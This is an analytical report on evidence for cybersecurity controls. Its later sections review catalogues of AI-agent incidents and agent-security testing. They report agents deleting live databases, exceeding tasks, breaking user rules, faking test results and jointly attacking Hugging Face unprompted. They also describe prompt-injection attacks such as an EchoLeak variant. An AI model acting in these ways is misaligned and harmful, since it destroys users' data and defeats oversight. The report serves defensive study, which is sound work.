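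Two insurers did find differences between products. At-Bay's customers who ran their own Microsoft email server had a claim rate of 0.19 per cent, compared with 0.14 per cent for Microsoft's cloud email and 0.07 per cent for Google's. Coalition found that firms with exposed devices from Fortinet, which makes VPNs, were three times as likely to claim. Differences between the firms that choose each product could explain part of these gaps.

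The evidence is also biased towards controls that researchers can observe. Most of the studies scanned networks from outside, which shows unpatched web servers and open ports but not backups, staff permissions or monitoring. Woods and Seymour call this the searchlight effect and warn against reading much into a lack of findings about a control. They add that attackers see the same exposed systems. That is a fair defence of using outside scans to study break-ins through those systems, but not to study payment fraud, which may not involve a break-in.

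Woods and Seymour found no evidence to support making specific controls mandatory. They prefer public services that help firms patch, such as the list of exploited flaws kept by the American agency CISA, and suggest that such services partly explain why patching ranks so high. CISA's list can't be much of the reason, because it started in November 2021, after the period BitSight and Marsh studied.

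Commercial interests are another reason for care. Companies rarely publish studies showing that their own products don't work. One of the 18 studies is a claims report from Coalition, which announced Seymour's arrival as a vice-president on 20 June 2023, about six weeks before the journal received the paper. The paper declares no potential conflict of interest. The Geneva Association (2026), an insurance industry think tank, lists both Woods and Seymour under Coalition in its acknowledgements. However, the review mostly recommends routine maintenance that nobody can charge much for, and Woods and Seymour say this makes them more confident in it.

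### When patching looks harmful

Woods had reached a gloomier conclusion in 2021, three years before the review. In *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), Woods and Böhme asked which security measures reduce harm and concluded that the answer was "unavailable based on current evidence". They relied on academic studies, which mostly had to use the few incidents that become public. The review added newer academic work and industry reports with access to claims.

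Woods and Böhme also explained how simple comparisons go wrong. How often a firm is compromised depends on its security, how hard attackers try, and how much there is to attack. A study that leaves out the last two can find that firms which install updates or spend more on security get hacked more.

Suppose there are 100 large firms and 900 small ones, and fast patching cuts the breach rate by a third in both groups:

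| Firms | Patch fast | Breached | Patch slowly | Breached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 80 | 16 (20%) | 20 | 6 (30%) |
| Small | 100 | 2 (2%) | 800 | 24 (3%) |
| All | 180 | 18 (10%) | 820 | 30 (3.7%) |

Overall, firms that patch fast are breached 2.7 times as often as those that patch slowly, because most large firms patch fast and attackers target large firms. Comparing firms of similar size would show the benefit of fast patching. Woods and Böhme found that security measures matter once a study accounts for threat and exposure, especially if it combines several indicators of security.

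Industry data covers enough incidents to study, but it doesn't always account for organization size. Marsh's figures, which the review relies on heavily, aren't adjusted for size. *Counting the costs* (2025), by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, concludes that policymakers still can't compare which interventions work best and depend largely on intuition and anecdote.

### Evidence against a short list

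A study of companies that host many customers' websites on shared servers suggests that security controls matter less than people think. It measured abuse, such as phishing pages, on the companies' networks. According to Woods and Seymour, the number of addresses and domains a company managed explained 71 per cent of the variance in abuse, and adding tens of security indicators explained only 3 per cent more.

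But a control that explains only a small share of the variance can still have a large effect. Suppose the companies' sizes typically differ from the average by a factor of ten, abuse grows in proportion to size, and half of the companies have some control. If size explains 71 per cent of the variance in abuse on a logarithmic scale, a control that explained another 3 per cent would have to cut abuse by about 60 per cent. If sizes typically differed by a factor of only three, the cut would be about 36 per cent. So the result shows that size predicts which company will have the most abuse far better than security does, but it doesn't show that security has little effect.

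*Digital Adoption and Cyber Security* (Jasiak, MacKenzie and Tuvaandorj, 2026) found that none of ten types of protective technology, from anti-malware to password security, was a statistically significant predictor of whether a Canadian firm reported an incident. The study combined two government surveys from 2021 covering 8,377 firms, weighted to represent about 180,000, and put more than 50 variables into one model. Large firms were 5.7 percentage points more likely to report an incident than small firms, manufacturers were 7.1 points more likely than professional services firms, and firms that used the cloud for confidential data were 6.7 points more likely than those that didn't.

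They may still have had an effect. The estimate for anti-malware is a drop of 3.4 percentage points, nearly a fifth of the 18 per cent of firms that reported an incident. The p-value of 0.33 implies a margin of error running from a drop of about 10 points to a rise of about 3. That range includes both halving the risk and having no effect.

The model is also a stricter test than Marsh's, because it estimates what each measure adds when all the others stay the same. Firms tend to adopt these measures together, so few firms in the survey differ in only one of them.

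Still, six of the ten estimates point towards more incidents, when most should point towards fewer if each measure strongly protected firms. Jasiak and colleagues treat their results as associations. As with Marsh's data, firms may buy protection after an attack, or notice more attacks once they have it. In the same model, firms with no security measures reported slightly fewer incidents, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

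### Six controls in Israel

The best survey evidence for a short list comes from Israel, where Gandal and colleagues asked firms about their controls and about attacks they had suffered in the past year. Woods and Seymour report that six easy controls together went with a fall in the share of firms attacked from 80 to 42 per cent. The six were:

- a strong password policy
- keeping systems up to date
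- two-factor authentication
- endpoint detection and response
- not using software that its maker no longer supports
- encrypting data, files and email

Two of the six concern patching or unsupported software, in line with the claims data. Hardening isn't on the list, although it has the highest relative risk in Marsh's table.

The drop from 80 to 42 per cent is a relative risk of 1.9, similar to what Marsh found for several single controls. Even if the six controls caused the whole difference and no firm yet had them, giving them to every firm would prevent 48 per cent of victimisation, which is less than half. If half of firms already had them, it would prevent 31 per cent.

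Confounding probably also inflates the study's result. Encrypting email limits what a thief can read but rarely keeps one out, so it may be on the list partly because careful firms tend to do it. But the study tests the six controls as a package, which is what the slogan is about, so firms that adopt all six together aren't a problem for the analysis. That may be one reason it found a difference when the Canadian study, which tested one measure at a time, didn't.

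### The puzzle of multi-factor authentication

Multi-factor authentication has the strongest evidence of any control when researchers count accounts, and some of the weakest when they count companies.

Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023), in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, studied business accounts on Microsoft's login service from April to September 2022. They estimated that attackers compromised 1.0071 per cent of accounts without multifactor authentication and 0.0079 per cent of accounts with it, a reduction of 99.2 per cent. Roughly half of the accounts lacked it, so using it on every account would have prevented about 98 per cent of the compromises. If account compromises were the only incidents that mattered, this one control would prevent nearly all of them.

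The team, all Microsoft employees, couldn't check every account. Specialists reviewed a set of accounts with suspicious activity, and the team used a random sample to estimate how many compromises the review had missed. Epidemiologists use this method to count drug users. The team then multiplied the confirmed compromises by 39 for accounts with the control and by 466 for accounts without it. With the same multiplier for both groups, the reduction would have been about 91 per cent, so the conclusion holds even if the scaling was badly off.

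A more direct test supports it. The team found 7,861 accounts with multi-factor authentication that attackers had tried to enter using leaked passwords. Multi-factor authentication stopped 98.6 per cent of these attacks. Good management can't explain that, because the attackers already had the right passwords. Codes sent by text message failed 1.66 per cent of the time, compared with just under 1 per cent for Microsoft's app.

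Marsh McLennan, by contrast, found a relative risk of only 1.44 for organisations that used the control for remote logins, administrators and sensitive data. Woods and Seymour offer three possible explanations without choosing one: organisations may roll out the control unevenly, Marsh's customers may face more capable attackers, or Marsh's simple statistics may be misleading.

**Uneven roll-out** can be tested with Microsoft's own rates. Take a company with 1,000 accounts and suppose that attackers compromise each account independently:

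| Accounts with the control | Expected compromised accounts in five months | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | Over 99.9% |
| 90% | 1.1 | 66% |
| 95% | 0.6 | 44% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 16% |
| All | 0.1 | 8% |

One compromised account usually isn't enough to cause a claim. Only 9.6 per cent of Marsh's organisations had an event in a whole year, while a company of this size without the control would have ten compromised accounts in five months. If each compromised account carries a small chance of a claim, covering 90 per cent of accounts should cut claims from stolen logins by almost 90 per cent. If one account were enough, the same coverage would lower the company's risk only from about 100 to 66 per cent, a relative risk of 1.5, which is close to Marsh's figure.

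Gaps in coverage could therefore explain Marsh's result only if they tend to be in the accounts attackers most want, such as those of administrators. Herzenstein (2026) describes one such gap in *No MFA, No Policy*, an article for a company that sells login software. International Control Services told its insurer, Travelers, that it used multi-factor authentication for administrators, but the control protected only the firewall, and ransomware attackers got in through an administrator's account.

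Wrong answers like this make a control look weaker, because some organisations in the "yes" group don't have it. If the true relative risk were 5 and a fifth of the "yes" answers were wrong, Marsh would have measured 2.8. About three in five "yes" answers would have to be wrong to lower the figure to 1.44.

**Tougher attackers** alone can't explain the gap either. In a Google study that Meyer and colleagues cite, extra login checks stopped every automated attack, 96 per cent of bulk phishing attacks and 76 per cent of targeted ones. Even if Marsh's customers had faced only targeted attacks on their logins, the relative risk should still have been about 4.

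Near-universal adoption wouldn't by itself explain why the control ranks low in Marsh's 2025 report, though Herzenstein offers it as another explanation. A relative risk compares the rates in two groups, so having few organisations in one group makes the estimate less certain but doesn't shrink it. In Marsh's 2023 data, hardening ranked first even though 96 per cent of organisations had it.

A simpler explanation for most of the puzzle is that Microsoft counted only compromised accounts, which multi-factor authentication exists to prevent, while Marsh counted every kind of claim. Multi-factor authentication does nothing about a flaw in a VPN device or an invoice from a fake supplier. If it stops 99 per cent of attacks that use stolen logins, and those attacks cause 31 per cent of claims at firms without it, then those firms have a relative risk of 1.44 for all claims. The 31 per cent figure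 is realistic. In Coalition's ransomware claims, for example, stolen credentials were the entry route in 27 per cent of cases.

The two results are compatible. A control can stop almost every attack of one kind and still prevent less than a third of incidents, because attackers have other ways in.

The account figures may also be too high now that criminals often hijack sessions. They run fake sites that pass the real login page through to the victim, then copy the cookie that keeps the user logged in. Codes and phone prompts don't stop this, but hardware security keys and other login methods tied to the real site's address do, because they don't work on the fake one.

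### A randomised trial of phishing training

Staff training ranks highly in claims data. Marsh McLennan's 2025 report placed awareness training and phishing tests fourth among 12 controls. In 2023, running test phishing campaigns at least once a year had a relative risk of 1.76, equivalent to 43 per cent fewer events. Unlike most controls, this one has been tested in randomised trials.

Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed a randomised trial of phishing training at UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare provider. The trial randomly assigned 19,789 employees to five groups, and everyone received a fake phishing email in each of eight months in 2023. In four of the groups, employees who clicked the link saw a training page. Each group's page was either fixed text or an interactive exercise, and either generic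 or tailored to the email the person had just fallen for. In the comparison group, employees who clicked saw only an error page.

On average across the ten emails, 13.8 per cent of the comparison group clicked, compared with between 11.9 and 12.2 per cent of each of the four trained groups. Ho and colleagues put the reduction at 9.5 per cent after adjusting for the emails and other factors. At the unadjusted rates, if 1,000 employees received the same email, about 138 would click without training and 120 with it.

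The wording of the email mattered far more. A message about a password drew clicks from 1.8 per cent of recipients, and one about holiday policy drew clicks from 30.8 per cent. If an employer sent the holiday email in January and the password email in June, clicks would fall by 94 per cent even if nobody had learned anything. Comparing the same staff before and after training, as some earlier studies did, can therefore make the training look very effective.

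Training had little effect partly because people ignored it. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and people finished only 24 per cent of them. Employees who finished an interactive session were 19 per cent less likely to fail later tests. Diligent people may simply be more likely to finish, but Ho and colleagues think the benefit may be real, because finishing a page of fixed text didn't help. However, people had to answer every question to finish the interactive version, so it may have selected more diligent people than the text did.

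The trial doesn't test exactly what Marsh measured. Even the comparison group received fake phishing emails, and all staff had to take a separate annual course. Ho and colleagues found no link between how recently someone had taken that course and whether they clicked, although they couldn't assign its timing at random. Phishing tests may also help in ways that clicks don't show, such as by getting staff to report suspicious emails sooner.

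Those gains would have to be very large to explain the claims figure. If claims fall in proportion to clicks, 9.5 per cent fewer clicks means 9.5 per cent fewer claims, or a relative risk of 1.1, and the effect is smaller if some claims don't start with phishing. The rest of the 1.76 probably comes from other differences between firms that run phishing tests and firms that don't.

The same split appears in earlier research that Ho and colleagues review. A study of 7,089 Korean organisations found that those spending more time on security training had fewer incidents. But in a 15-month randomised trial of 14,000 employees by Lain and colleagues, people who got the training pages clicked slightly more often than those who didn't. In a smaller follow-up, training reduced clicks a little, but no more than emails warning staff about the consequences of failing again.

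Risk & Insurance, using Marsh's 2025 data, reports that the quality of training matters more than its frequency, and that firms using realistic, updated simulations do better. The trial gives this little support, because the tailored pages did no better than the generic ones.

Woods and Seymour rank hardening and patching highest, but they had no randomised trial of either control to draw on. Both have a much clearer technical reason to work than a training page that most people close within seconds. But a trial could still show a much smaller effect than the claims data do.

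## Does harm from AI agents come from a few causes?

For ordinary intrusions, claims data and academic studies at least agree on patching and exposure. The evidence on AI agents is less developed and consists mostly of lists of incidents. Three groups published such lists in 2026. The lists suggest that much of the real harm comes from agents making mistakes without being attacked, while researchers mostly demonstrate prompt injection.

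Wang and colleagues collected the incidents that they went on to recreate in experiments, including the Replit deletion. Kumar and colleagues compiled the Agent Incident Registry. Halamish and Tokarev (2026), in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, analysed public reports for Cyera, a data security company. The last row of the table follows from the numbers above it:

| | Wang and colleagues | Kumar and colleagues | Halamish and Tokarev |
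|---|---|---|---|
| Period | January 2025 to October 2026 | 2022 to September 2026 | September 2023 to May 2026 |
| Cases | 199 | 487 | 344 |
| Cases with real harm | 72 | 184 | not given |
| Harm with no attacker | 62 | 87 | 188 |
| No-attacker share | 86% of harms | 47% of harms | 55% of cases |

### Why the shares differ

The three groups counted different things, and Wang and colleagues were the strictest. They used AI agents to find 253 reported incidents on the web and then compare each report with the most detailed source available, such as the company's own account. They had to correct 76 of the reports, and two conflicted with their sources. According to one headline, for example, an AI agent deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

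The team kept 199 incidents in which an action the agent chose caused harm or served an attacker's goal. This rule excludes criminals' use of their own agents, because those agents do what their owner wants. Only 72 of the 199 did harm outside a test or demonstration. The others were 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated on real products, 28 failures in AI companies' own evaluations, and 10 attack campaigns from threat reports.

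"No attacker" here means that nobody attacked or misdirected the agent. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks began coordinating on a message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had directed the agents to attack, but Hugging Face still suffered an intrusion.

The Agent Incident Registry has much broader inclusion rules. Kumar and colleagues also included events in which the AI system was attacked or a person acted on its output, as well as events involving physical autonomous machines that don't use generative AI. Their tables imply that these machines account for 43 of the 87 harms without an adversary. The machines aren't AI agents in the sense used here, because no language model chooses their actions. Of the 81 harms in which a generative system itself acted, 34 (42 per cent) had no adversary.

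This narrower count moves the Registry further from the 86 per cent. It includes 44 harms from attacks seen in the wild, whereas Wang and colleagues have only ten harms with an attacker. Part of that difference is probably because Wang and colleagues leave out criminal owners. They also list ten attack campaigns separately, which explains a little more. If all ten did real harm, the no-attacker share would be 62 of 82, or 76 per cent. The searches also differed, as Kumar and colleagues looked through vulnerability advisories, supply-chain reports and threat intelligence, among other sources, and those mostly describe attacks.

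Halamish and Tokarev started from 7,246 public reports, used an AI model to clean and group them, and then reviewed the results by hand. They found 344 cases relevant to businesses. In 188 of these, or 55 per cent, an AI system damaged a company's live systems with no attacker involved. They don't break down the other 156, some of which may have done no harm. If 50 of them did none, the 188 would make up 64 per cent of the harmful cases.

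Some of their numbers are inconsistent. Their three categories of no-attacker cases total 218 instead of 188, perhaps because some cases belong to two categories. Financial harm covers 19 incidents in the text but ten in the chart. One of their examples, a leak of customer records from a Sears chatbot, happened through a database or interface that was open to the public, which sounds more like a mistake by the people who set it up than something an agent did.

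The three lists aren't independent, either. The Replit deletion appears in more than one, and both Kumar and colleagues and Halamish and Tokarev drew on existing incident databases. The high share of incidents without an attacker in all three lists is therefore weaker evidence than it would be in three separate samples.

### Demonstrated weaknesses and actual harm

Prompt injection is the largest cause in the collection that Wang and colleagues built, at 82 of 199 incidents (41 per cent). It accounts for only two of the 72 real harms:

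| Cause | What the agent did | All 199 incidents | The 72 real harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted instruction (prompt injection) | Followed text in a web page, email or document | 82 | 2 |
| Unchecked authority | Took a major step that a human process would have checked | 27 | 21 |
| Goal overreach | Went beyond its task to reach its goal | 27 | 10 |
| Wrong target | Acted on the wrong database, folder, recipient or amount | 25 | 23 |
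| Instruction disregard | Broke an explicit rule from its user | 8 | 7 |
| Other causes | For example, used a malicious add-on tool | 30 | 9 |

Researchers staged 76 of the 82 prompt injections. People rarely stage wrong-target accidents, so 23 of those 25 did real harm. In one, an agent running a cryptocurrency wallet sent a stranger about $441,000 because it used the wrong unit for the token amount.

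Most of the Registry's records also describe potential rather than actual harm. Of its 487 records, 285 are vulnerability disclosures or research demonstrations, and only five of those involved harm to a real party. The other 202 records, which cover attacks in the wild and failures without an adversary, include 179 harms.

A single prolific source can shift these totals. One independent research site is the main source for 75 of the 336 records in which a generative system acted, and none of the 75 involved real harm. Excluding that site's records raises the share involving real harm from 24 to 31 per cent, and excluding those from the ten largest sources raises it to 40 per cent.

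Prompt injection is the most common demonstrated weakness, while ordinary mistakes are the most common cause of the harms that Wang and colleagues found. In the full Registry, failures without an adversary account for 87 harms, compared with 92 for attacks.

Test suites can miss ordinary mistakes. Kumar and colleagues found that all 1,054 test cases in InjecAgent, a test suite for agents, are prompt injections, so an agent could pass every one and still delete its owner's database by mistake.

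A low harm count in these lists doesn't show that prompt injection is a minor risk, though, because it may partly reflect fixes that prevented attacks. When a researcher reports a flaw and the maker fixes it, the lists record only a harmless demonstration.

A successful injection is also harder to notice than an accident. The agent disclosed data in 44 of the 76 demonstrated injections, and a company may never learn that somebody copied its files. The most common real harm was data loss (32 of 72), which is obvious once somebody looks for the files. But the catalogue has 62 harms without an attacker and two from injection, so the true numbers would be equal only if harms from injection were 31 times less likely to be recorded. Underreporting alone seems unlikely to explain a gap that large.

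### How concentrated are the causes?

Wrong targets and unchecked authority account for 44 of the 72 harms (61 per cent). Adding goal overreach and instruction disregard brings the total to 61 (85 per cent). A few causes seem to account for most of the harms, but the list has only nine causes, and the shares depend on how the team assigned causes to harms.

Most accidents have several causes. In the Replit case, the broken rule, the tests on the live database and the agent's credentials could each count as the cause. Wang and colleagues give each incident one label, for the cause closest to the agent's decision, and use "unchecked authority" only when no other label fits. Under a different rule, many of the deletions now labeled "wrong target" could have been labeled "unchecked authority". The Registry allows several labels per record, with an average of 2.14. Its labels come from a list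 of ten agent risks by OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance.

Different labellers also disagree. Wang and colleagues had another AI model label the 72 harms again without seeing the first labels. Its labels matched the first ones in 66 cases on whether there was an attacker, but in only 55 on the cause. If all six disagreements about the attacker went in the same direction, the no-attacker share would be as low as 78 or as high as 94 per cent, so the finding that most harms had no attacker is fairly secure. The ranking of causes is less certain, because wrong targets and unchecked authority are only two incidents apart. The agreement may also slightly overstate how reliable the labels are, since the same model had earlier settled disagreements between the first two labellers.

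Accounts of the same incident sometimes give different causes. Halamish and Tokarev write that an agent at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, decided to delete and recreate part of a production environment, which led to an outage of about 13 hours. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls, according to a PC Gamer article that Wang and colleagues cite. Both accounts could be right, because an agent can only carry out a bad decision if its permissions allow it, but whoever compiles the incident catalogue has to choose one cause.

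Halamish and Tokarev sort their cases by type of damage instead of cause. Deletion and destruction of code make up 65 of their 137 cases of real-world damage. They report that in almost all of these, a coding agent had access to a command line or code repository, with no confirmation step for destructive commands. They conclude that requiring a person's approval for irreversible actions would cover most of the 65.

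### Why the lists give no failure rate

A confirmation step probably helps, since a person can refuse a deletion. But the 65 cases can't show how much it helps, because nobody has counted the agents that run without the step and never delete anything important. Suppose that 900 of every 1,000 coding agents have no confirmation step, and that 2 per cent of agents delete something important each year whether they have the step or not. Then 18 of the 20 deletions, or 90 per cent, would involve agents without the step, but the relative risk would be 1 and adding the step would prevent none of them.

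Every other comparison in the lists has the same problem. Coding agents are involved in 67 of the 199 incidents that Wang and colleagues kept, more than any other kind of agent, but they may also do the most work. Anthropic's products appear in 53 incidents, OpenAI's in 50 and Google's in 22. Wang and colleagues think these counts reflect the size and openness of each company's user base. The totals for Anthropic and OpenAI also include incidents from their own evaluations, so publishing its failures makes a company look worse.

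Growth over time is just as hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues found 13 accidents (incidents without an attacker) in 2025 and 77 in the first ten months of 2026, about seven times as many per month. Incidents with an attacker rose from 50 to 59, about 1.4 times as many per month. If people used agents ten times as much in 2026 as in 2025, reported accidents would have fallen relative to use.

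Halamish and Tokarev saw a similar jump from December 2025 and attribute it to companies letting agents act unattended. That is plausible because an unattended agent can do more before anyone steps in. But more companies also started using agents in those months, and public reports aren't enough to separate the two effects.

Reporting also favors dramatic failures, such as an agent wiping a production database. An agent that invents a few records may go unnoticed for months. Halamish and Tokarev found 23 cases of hidden damage, such as fake test results that concealed broken code, but acknowledge that they almost certainly undercounted failures that leave no trace. The Registry's searches were in English, so it probably misses incidents reported only in other languages.

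Kumar and colleagues accept that their counts can't show how often agents fail or how well a control works. They compare their approach to that of NASA, which collects voluntary reports of aviation incidents and says these reports can't show how often such incidents happen. They also disclose that their employer sells agent-security products, which could have affected what they collected and how they labelled it.

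### What have insurers published?

Insurers could supply some of the missing numbers, because they know how many of their customers had no loss. None appears to have published a count of claims caused by AI agents.

The closest evidence comes from Resilience's *2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report* (2026), which covers the claims of a cyber insurer whose customers have average revenue of about $2 billion. The insurer had no losses from prompt injection, attacks on AI models or misuse of agents in the first half of 2026. Deceiving people remained the main cause of losses and accounted for 85.3 per cent of the money lost.

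The zero may reflect a small number of loss-making claims. Resilience had 45.9 claims per 100 policies in that half-year, but only 3.4 per cent of them led to a loss, or about 16 per 1,000 policies. It doesn't publish how many policies it has. If it had 1,000, and agents caused a tenth of loss-making claims on average, there would still be nearly a one in five chance of seeing none caused by agents.

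The customers also differ from the victims in the catalogues. Wang and colleagues include a man whose agent deleted his wife's photographs and a user whose assistant deleted more than 200 emails, and people like these don't hold corporate cyber policies. A large company that restores a deleted table from last night's backup may not have a loss worth claiming.

Resilience expects losses to follow, because autonomous agents have already carried out attacks. It also describes criminals who used cloned voices of a chief executive and a lawyer to persuade a finance chief to wire money, all of which the insurer recovered. People committed that fraud using AI, so it doesn't show how often agents cause losses.

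The insurer Allianz reports some AI claims, but the ones it names have little to do with agents. LiveNews.co.nz's *Allianz* (2026), a copy of the company's press release, mentions accidents blamed on faulty AI safety systems in vehicles, and shareholder lawsuits over misleading statements about AI. Allianz thinks these cases could cost insurers around $100 million in total. AI wouldn't rank among the top 20 causes of loss in its current claims data, although businesses in its annual survey ranked AI as their second-biggest risk.

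One reason for the gap is how insurers record claims. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that many AI losses are recorded as cyber, directors' liability or product liability claims, and that most insurers aren't yet set up to track them. Even with better records, it would be difficult to prove AI's role in a loss. Allianz's *AI Risk* describes a large "grey area" in which AI probably contributed to a loss but nobody can show it.

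Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* reports that, in a survey by the insurance broker Gallagher, one in five insurance professionals had clients who had already suffered losses linked to AI. The share of clients with such losses could be much lower, because each professional may deal with many clients. If each had 200, and one client in 1,000 had suffered such a loss, 18 per cent of the professionals would know of at least one. The survey also covers AI in general, so it gives no figure for agents.

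Claims data leave out losses that policies exclude. Insurance Business reports that insurers have moved towards either covering AI losses explicitly or excluding them. *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Rooprai and Saini, 2026) reports that MSIG, QBE and Beazley are among the insurers reviewing their policies. It is unclear whether an autonomous AI system fits a policy's definition of an attacker. If a policy pays only for attacks, a company whose own agent deletes its database can't claim for the loss, and the most common kind of harm in the collection by Wang and colleagues would be missing from that insurer's data.

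## What do current recommendations for securing AI agents rest on?

Current recommendations for securing AI agents rest mainly on expert judgement and analogies with older security controls, because nobody has data on how much any one control lowers the risk in everyday use. Companies are deploying agents anyway and need guidance. The best-known list comes from OWASP, a nonprofit whose ten agent risks the Agent Incident Registry uses as labels.

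### Old controls and their agent counterparts

Most advice for securing agents adapts something that organisations already do with staff and software. Two summaries of OWASP's guidance contain four of the five counterparts in the table below. They are *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides by a co-leader of OWASP's work on agents, and Resilient Cyber's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, by a member of the review board.

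| Established control | How it works | Agent counterpart | How it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting administrator rights | Malware run from an ordinary account can't change the whole machine | Narrow, short-lived credentials | A login token covers one task and then expires, so a misled agent can do little with it |
| Application control | Programs not on an approved list can't run | Permitted tools or commands | Software around the model refuses any other call |
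| Closing exposed services | Outsiders have fewer ways in | Limits on network access | The agent can contact only approved addresses |
| Backups | Staff restore what an intruder destroyed | Reversible actions | A deletion can be undone for some days |
| Logging | Staff notice an intrusion and trace it | Action records | A record of every tool call, stored where the agent can't edit it |

Both summaries omit one counterpart, making actions reversible. Sotiropoulos's ten recommendations, from cleaning up inputs to regular attack exercises, all aim to prevent, detect or contain harm rather than undo it. Yet data loss was the most common real harm in the collection by Wang and colleagues. A recent backup that the agent couldn't reach would have let people recover from many of those losses in an afternoon.

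### Where the match breaks

Patching does well in most of the claims studies, but no patch removes prompt injection. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) compares prompt injection with an older attack, in which intruders slipped code into a computer's memory as data and got the machine to run it. Operating systems now mark areas of memory as either for data or for running code. Nobody can reliably separate data from instructions in the text a language model reads, so a filter that looks for injected instructions only lowers the odds that an attack succeeds.

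Patching still matters for the software around the model. OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, had more than 100 published vulnerabilities, five of them critical, within about five months of its release in November 2025.

Authentication proves who is asking, but not whether the instruction is legitimate. Sotiropoulos describes a variant of EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant. The attacker hides instructions in an email to someone at a company. When an employee later asks Copilot to summarise the thread, Copilot follows the hidden instructions and sends earlier emails and attachments out of the company. The employee had logged in and Copilot had permission to read those emails, so multi-factor authentication would not detect the attack.

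Stronger identity checks narrow this gap but don't close it. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) presents a gateway that approves or refuses an agent's tool calls and checks a cryptographic signature on every user message, so text that only claims to come from the owner carries no authority. This works well when the attacker is someone else in a shared chat. But Kodathala notes that the signature check doesn't restrain an injection acting under the current user's authority. Only the gateway's other rules apply there, such as limits on whom the agent may email.

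Access checks also don't stop an agent that makes a mistake while using valid permissions. The wallet agent that sent a stranger about $441,000 had permission to make payments, so a narrower credential would have helped only if it also capped the amount. Kodathala also says the gateway doesn't cover an authorised owner taking a destructive action that the rules permit. This gap is large, because most of the real harms that Wang and colleagues found involved no attacker.

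A list of permitted tools restricts an agent only as much as its broadest entry does. If the list includes a command line, the agent can delete files, download programs and run them through that one approved tool. Coding agents, which caused nearly all the deletions that Halamish and Tokarev counted, usually need a command line. A list also fails if the agent has another way to act. When Kodathala left two agents' built-in tools switched on alongside the gateway, the model used those tools and never went through the gateway.

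Limiting an AI agent's network access resembles closing an exposed service, but it mostly helps by stopping data from leaving rather than by keeping outsiders out. The agent still brings in outsiders' text when it reads email and web pages. In the EchoLeak case, the limit would stop data from leaving only if the attacker's address was not on the approved list.

### Testing the analogy on four agents

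Pirch and colleagues took the analogy further and treated the whole agent as an operating system. They compare the language model to an untrusted user, and the software that runs the model to the kernel, the core part of the system that decides what each user and program may access. A good operating system stays safe when a user falls for a scam, and they argue that an agent should stay safe when somebody fools its model.

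They tested this on OpenClaw and three similar agents. IronClaw is a security-focused rewrite, Nanobot is deliberately small, and NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside a locked-down container. They tried up to 16 attacks on each agent, either by sending it a chat message or by installing a malicious add-on, and reset the machine to the same clean state every time. They judged the results by monitoring the machine for forbidden file changes and connections, rather than relying on the agent's report.

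The table shows how many attacks worked. Some attacks didn't apply to some agents, usually because the agent lacked the feature under attack.

| What the attacks tested | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over how tools run | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Separation between users and between add-ons | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Sandboxing | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
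| Limits on messages and web access | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Protection of logs | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| All | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

Sandboxing, which limits a program to approved files and connections, carried over best to AI agents. The three agents with a sandbox let through 2 of 15 such attacks, while OpenClaw, which has none by default, let through all five. But Nanobot's sandbox is also off by default, and Pirch and colleagues switched it on for the test, so a user who kept the default settings would not have had that protection.

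NemoClaw is the closest to a proper comparison because it is OpenClaw plus a wrapper. The wrapper stopped five of the 16 attacks. Four were attempts to change protected files or settings or to steal secrets, and the fifth was an attempt to open an arbitrary web page. The two set-ups used different chat services, so the comparison isn't exact, but it shows the wrapper's effect much better than a comparison with IronClaw, which is a different program.

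Separation between users was the conventional protection that carried over worst to AI agents. An operating system gives each program its own memory, whereas these agents put the output of every tool into the same running text, or context. In one attack, one user told the agent a secret and another asked for it. All four agents revealed it, and all four also sent messages to strangers on request. Pirch and colleagues think designers could give each tool call a fresh context containing only the data it needs, but none of the four agents did this.

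Their results don't quite support their view that the choice of model hardly matters. The main tests used Qwen3.5, an open-weight model. When they reran the same attacks with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the number that succeeded fell from 16 to 5 on OpenClaw, but only from 7 to 6 on IronClaw. The OpenClaw figure of 5 is a low estimate, because they didn't rewrite the attacks to get round the stronger model's refusals, as a real attacker would. Still, most of the protection on OpenClaw, the badly protected agent, came from the model.

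Like the CIS percentages, the counts treat every attack as equally common. They also count an attack as successful if it worked in any of three tries, so one that works 30 per cent of the time would count as a success about two times in three. The study leaves out coding agents on the grounds that their makers control them more tightly, but coding agents were involved in more of the incidents that Wang and colleagues collected than any other kind of agent.

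### How OWASP chose ten agent risks

OWASP (2025) published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025, and describes the list as peer-reviewed and the work of more than 100 experts. Its leaders gave an account in Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, and named a real case for six of the ten entries:

| | Risk | What goes wrong | Case named |
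|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent goal hijack | Planted text changes what the agent is trying to do | EchoLeak |
| 2 | Tool misuse | The agent uses a permitted tool in a harmful way | Amazon Q, a coding assistant |
| 3 | Identity and privilege abuse | The agent acts with credentials it shouldn't have | none |
| 4 | Supply chain | Somebody has tampered with an outside tool or model | a connector to GitHub, the code-hosting site |
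| 5 | Unexpected code execution | The agent runs an attacker's code | AutoGPT, an early agent |
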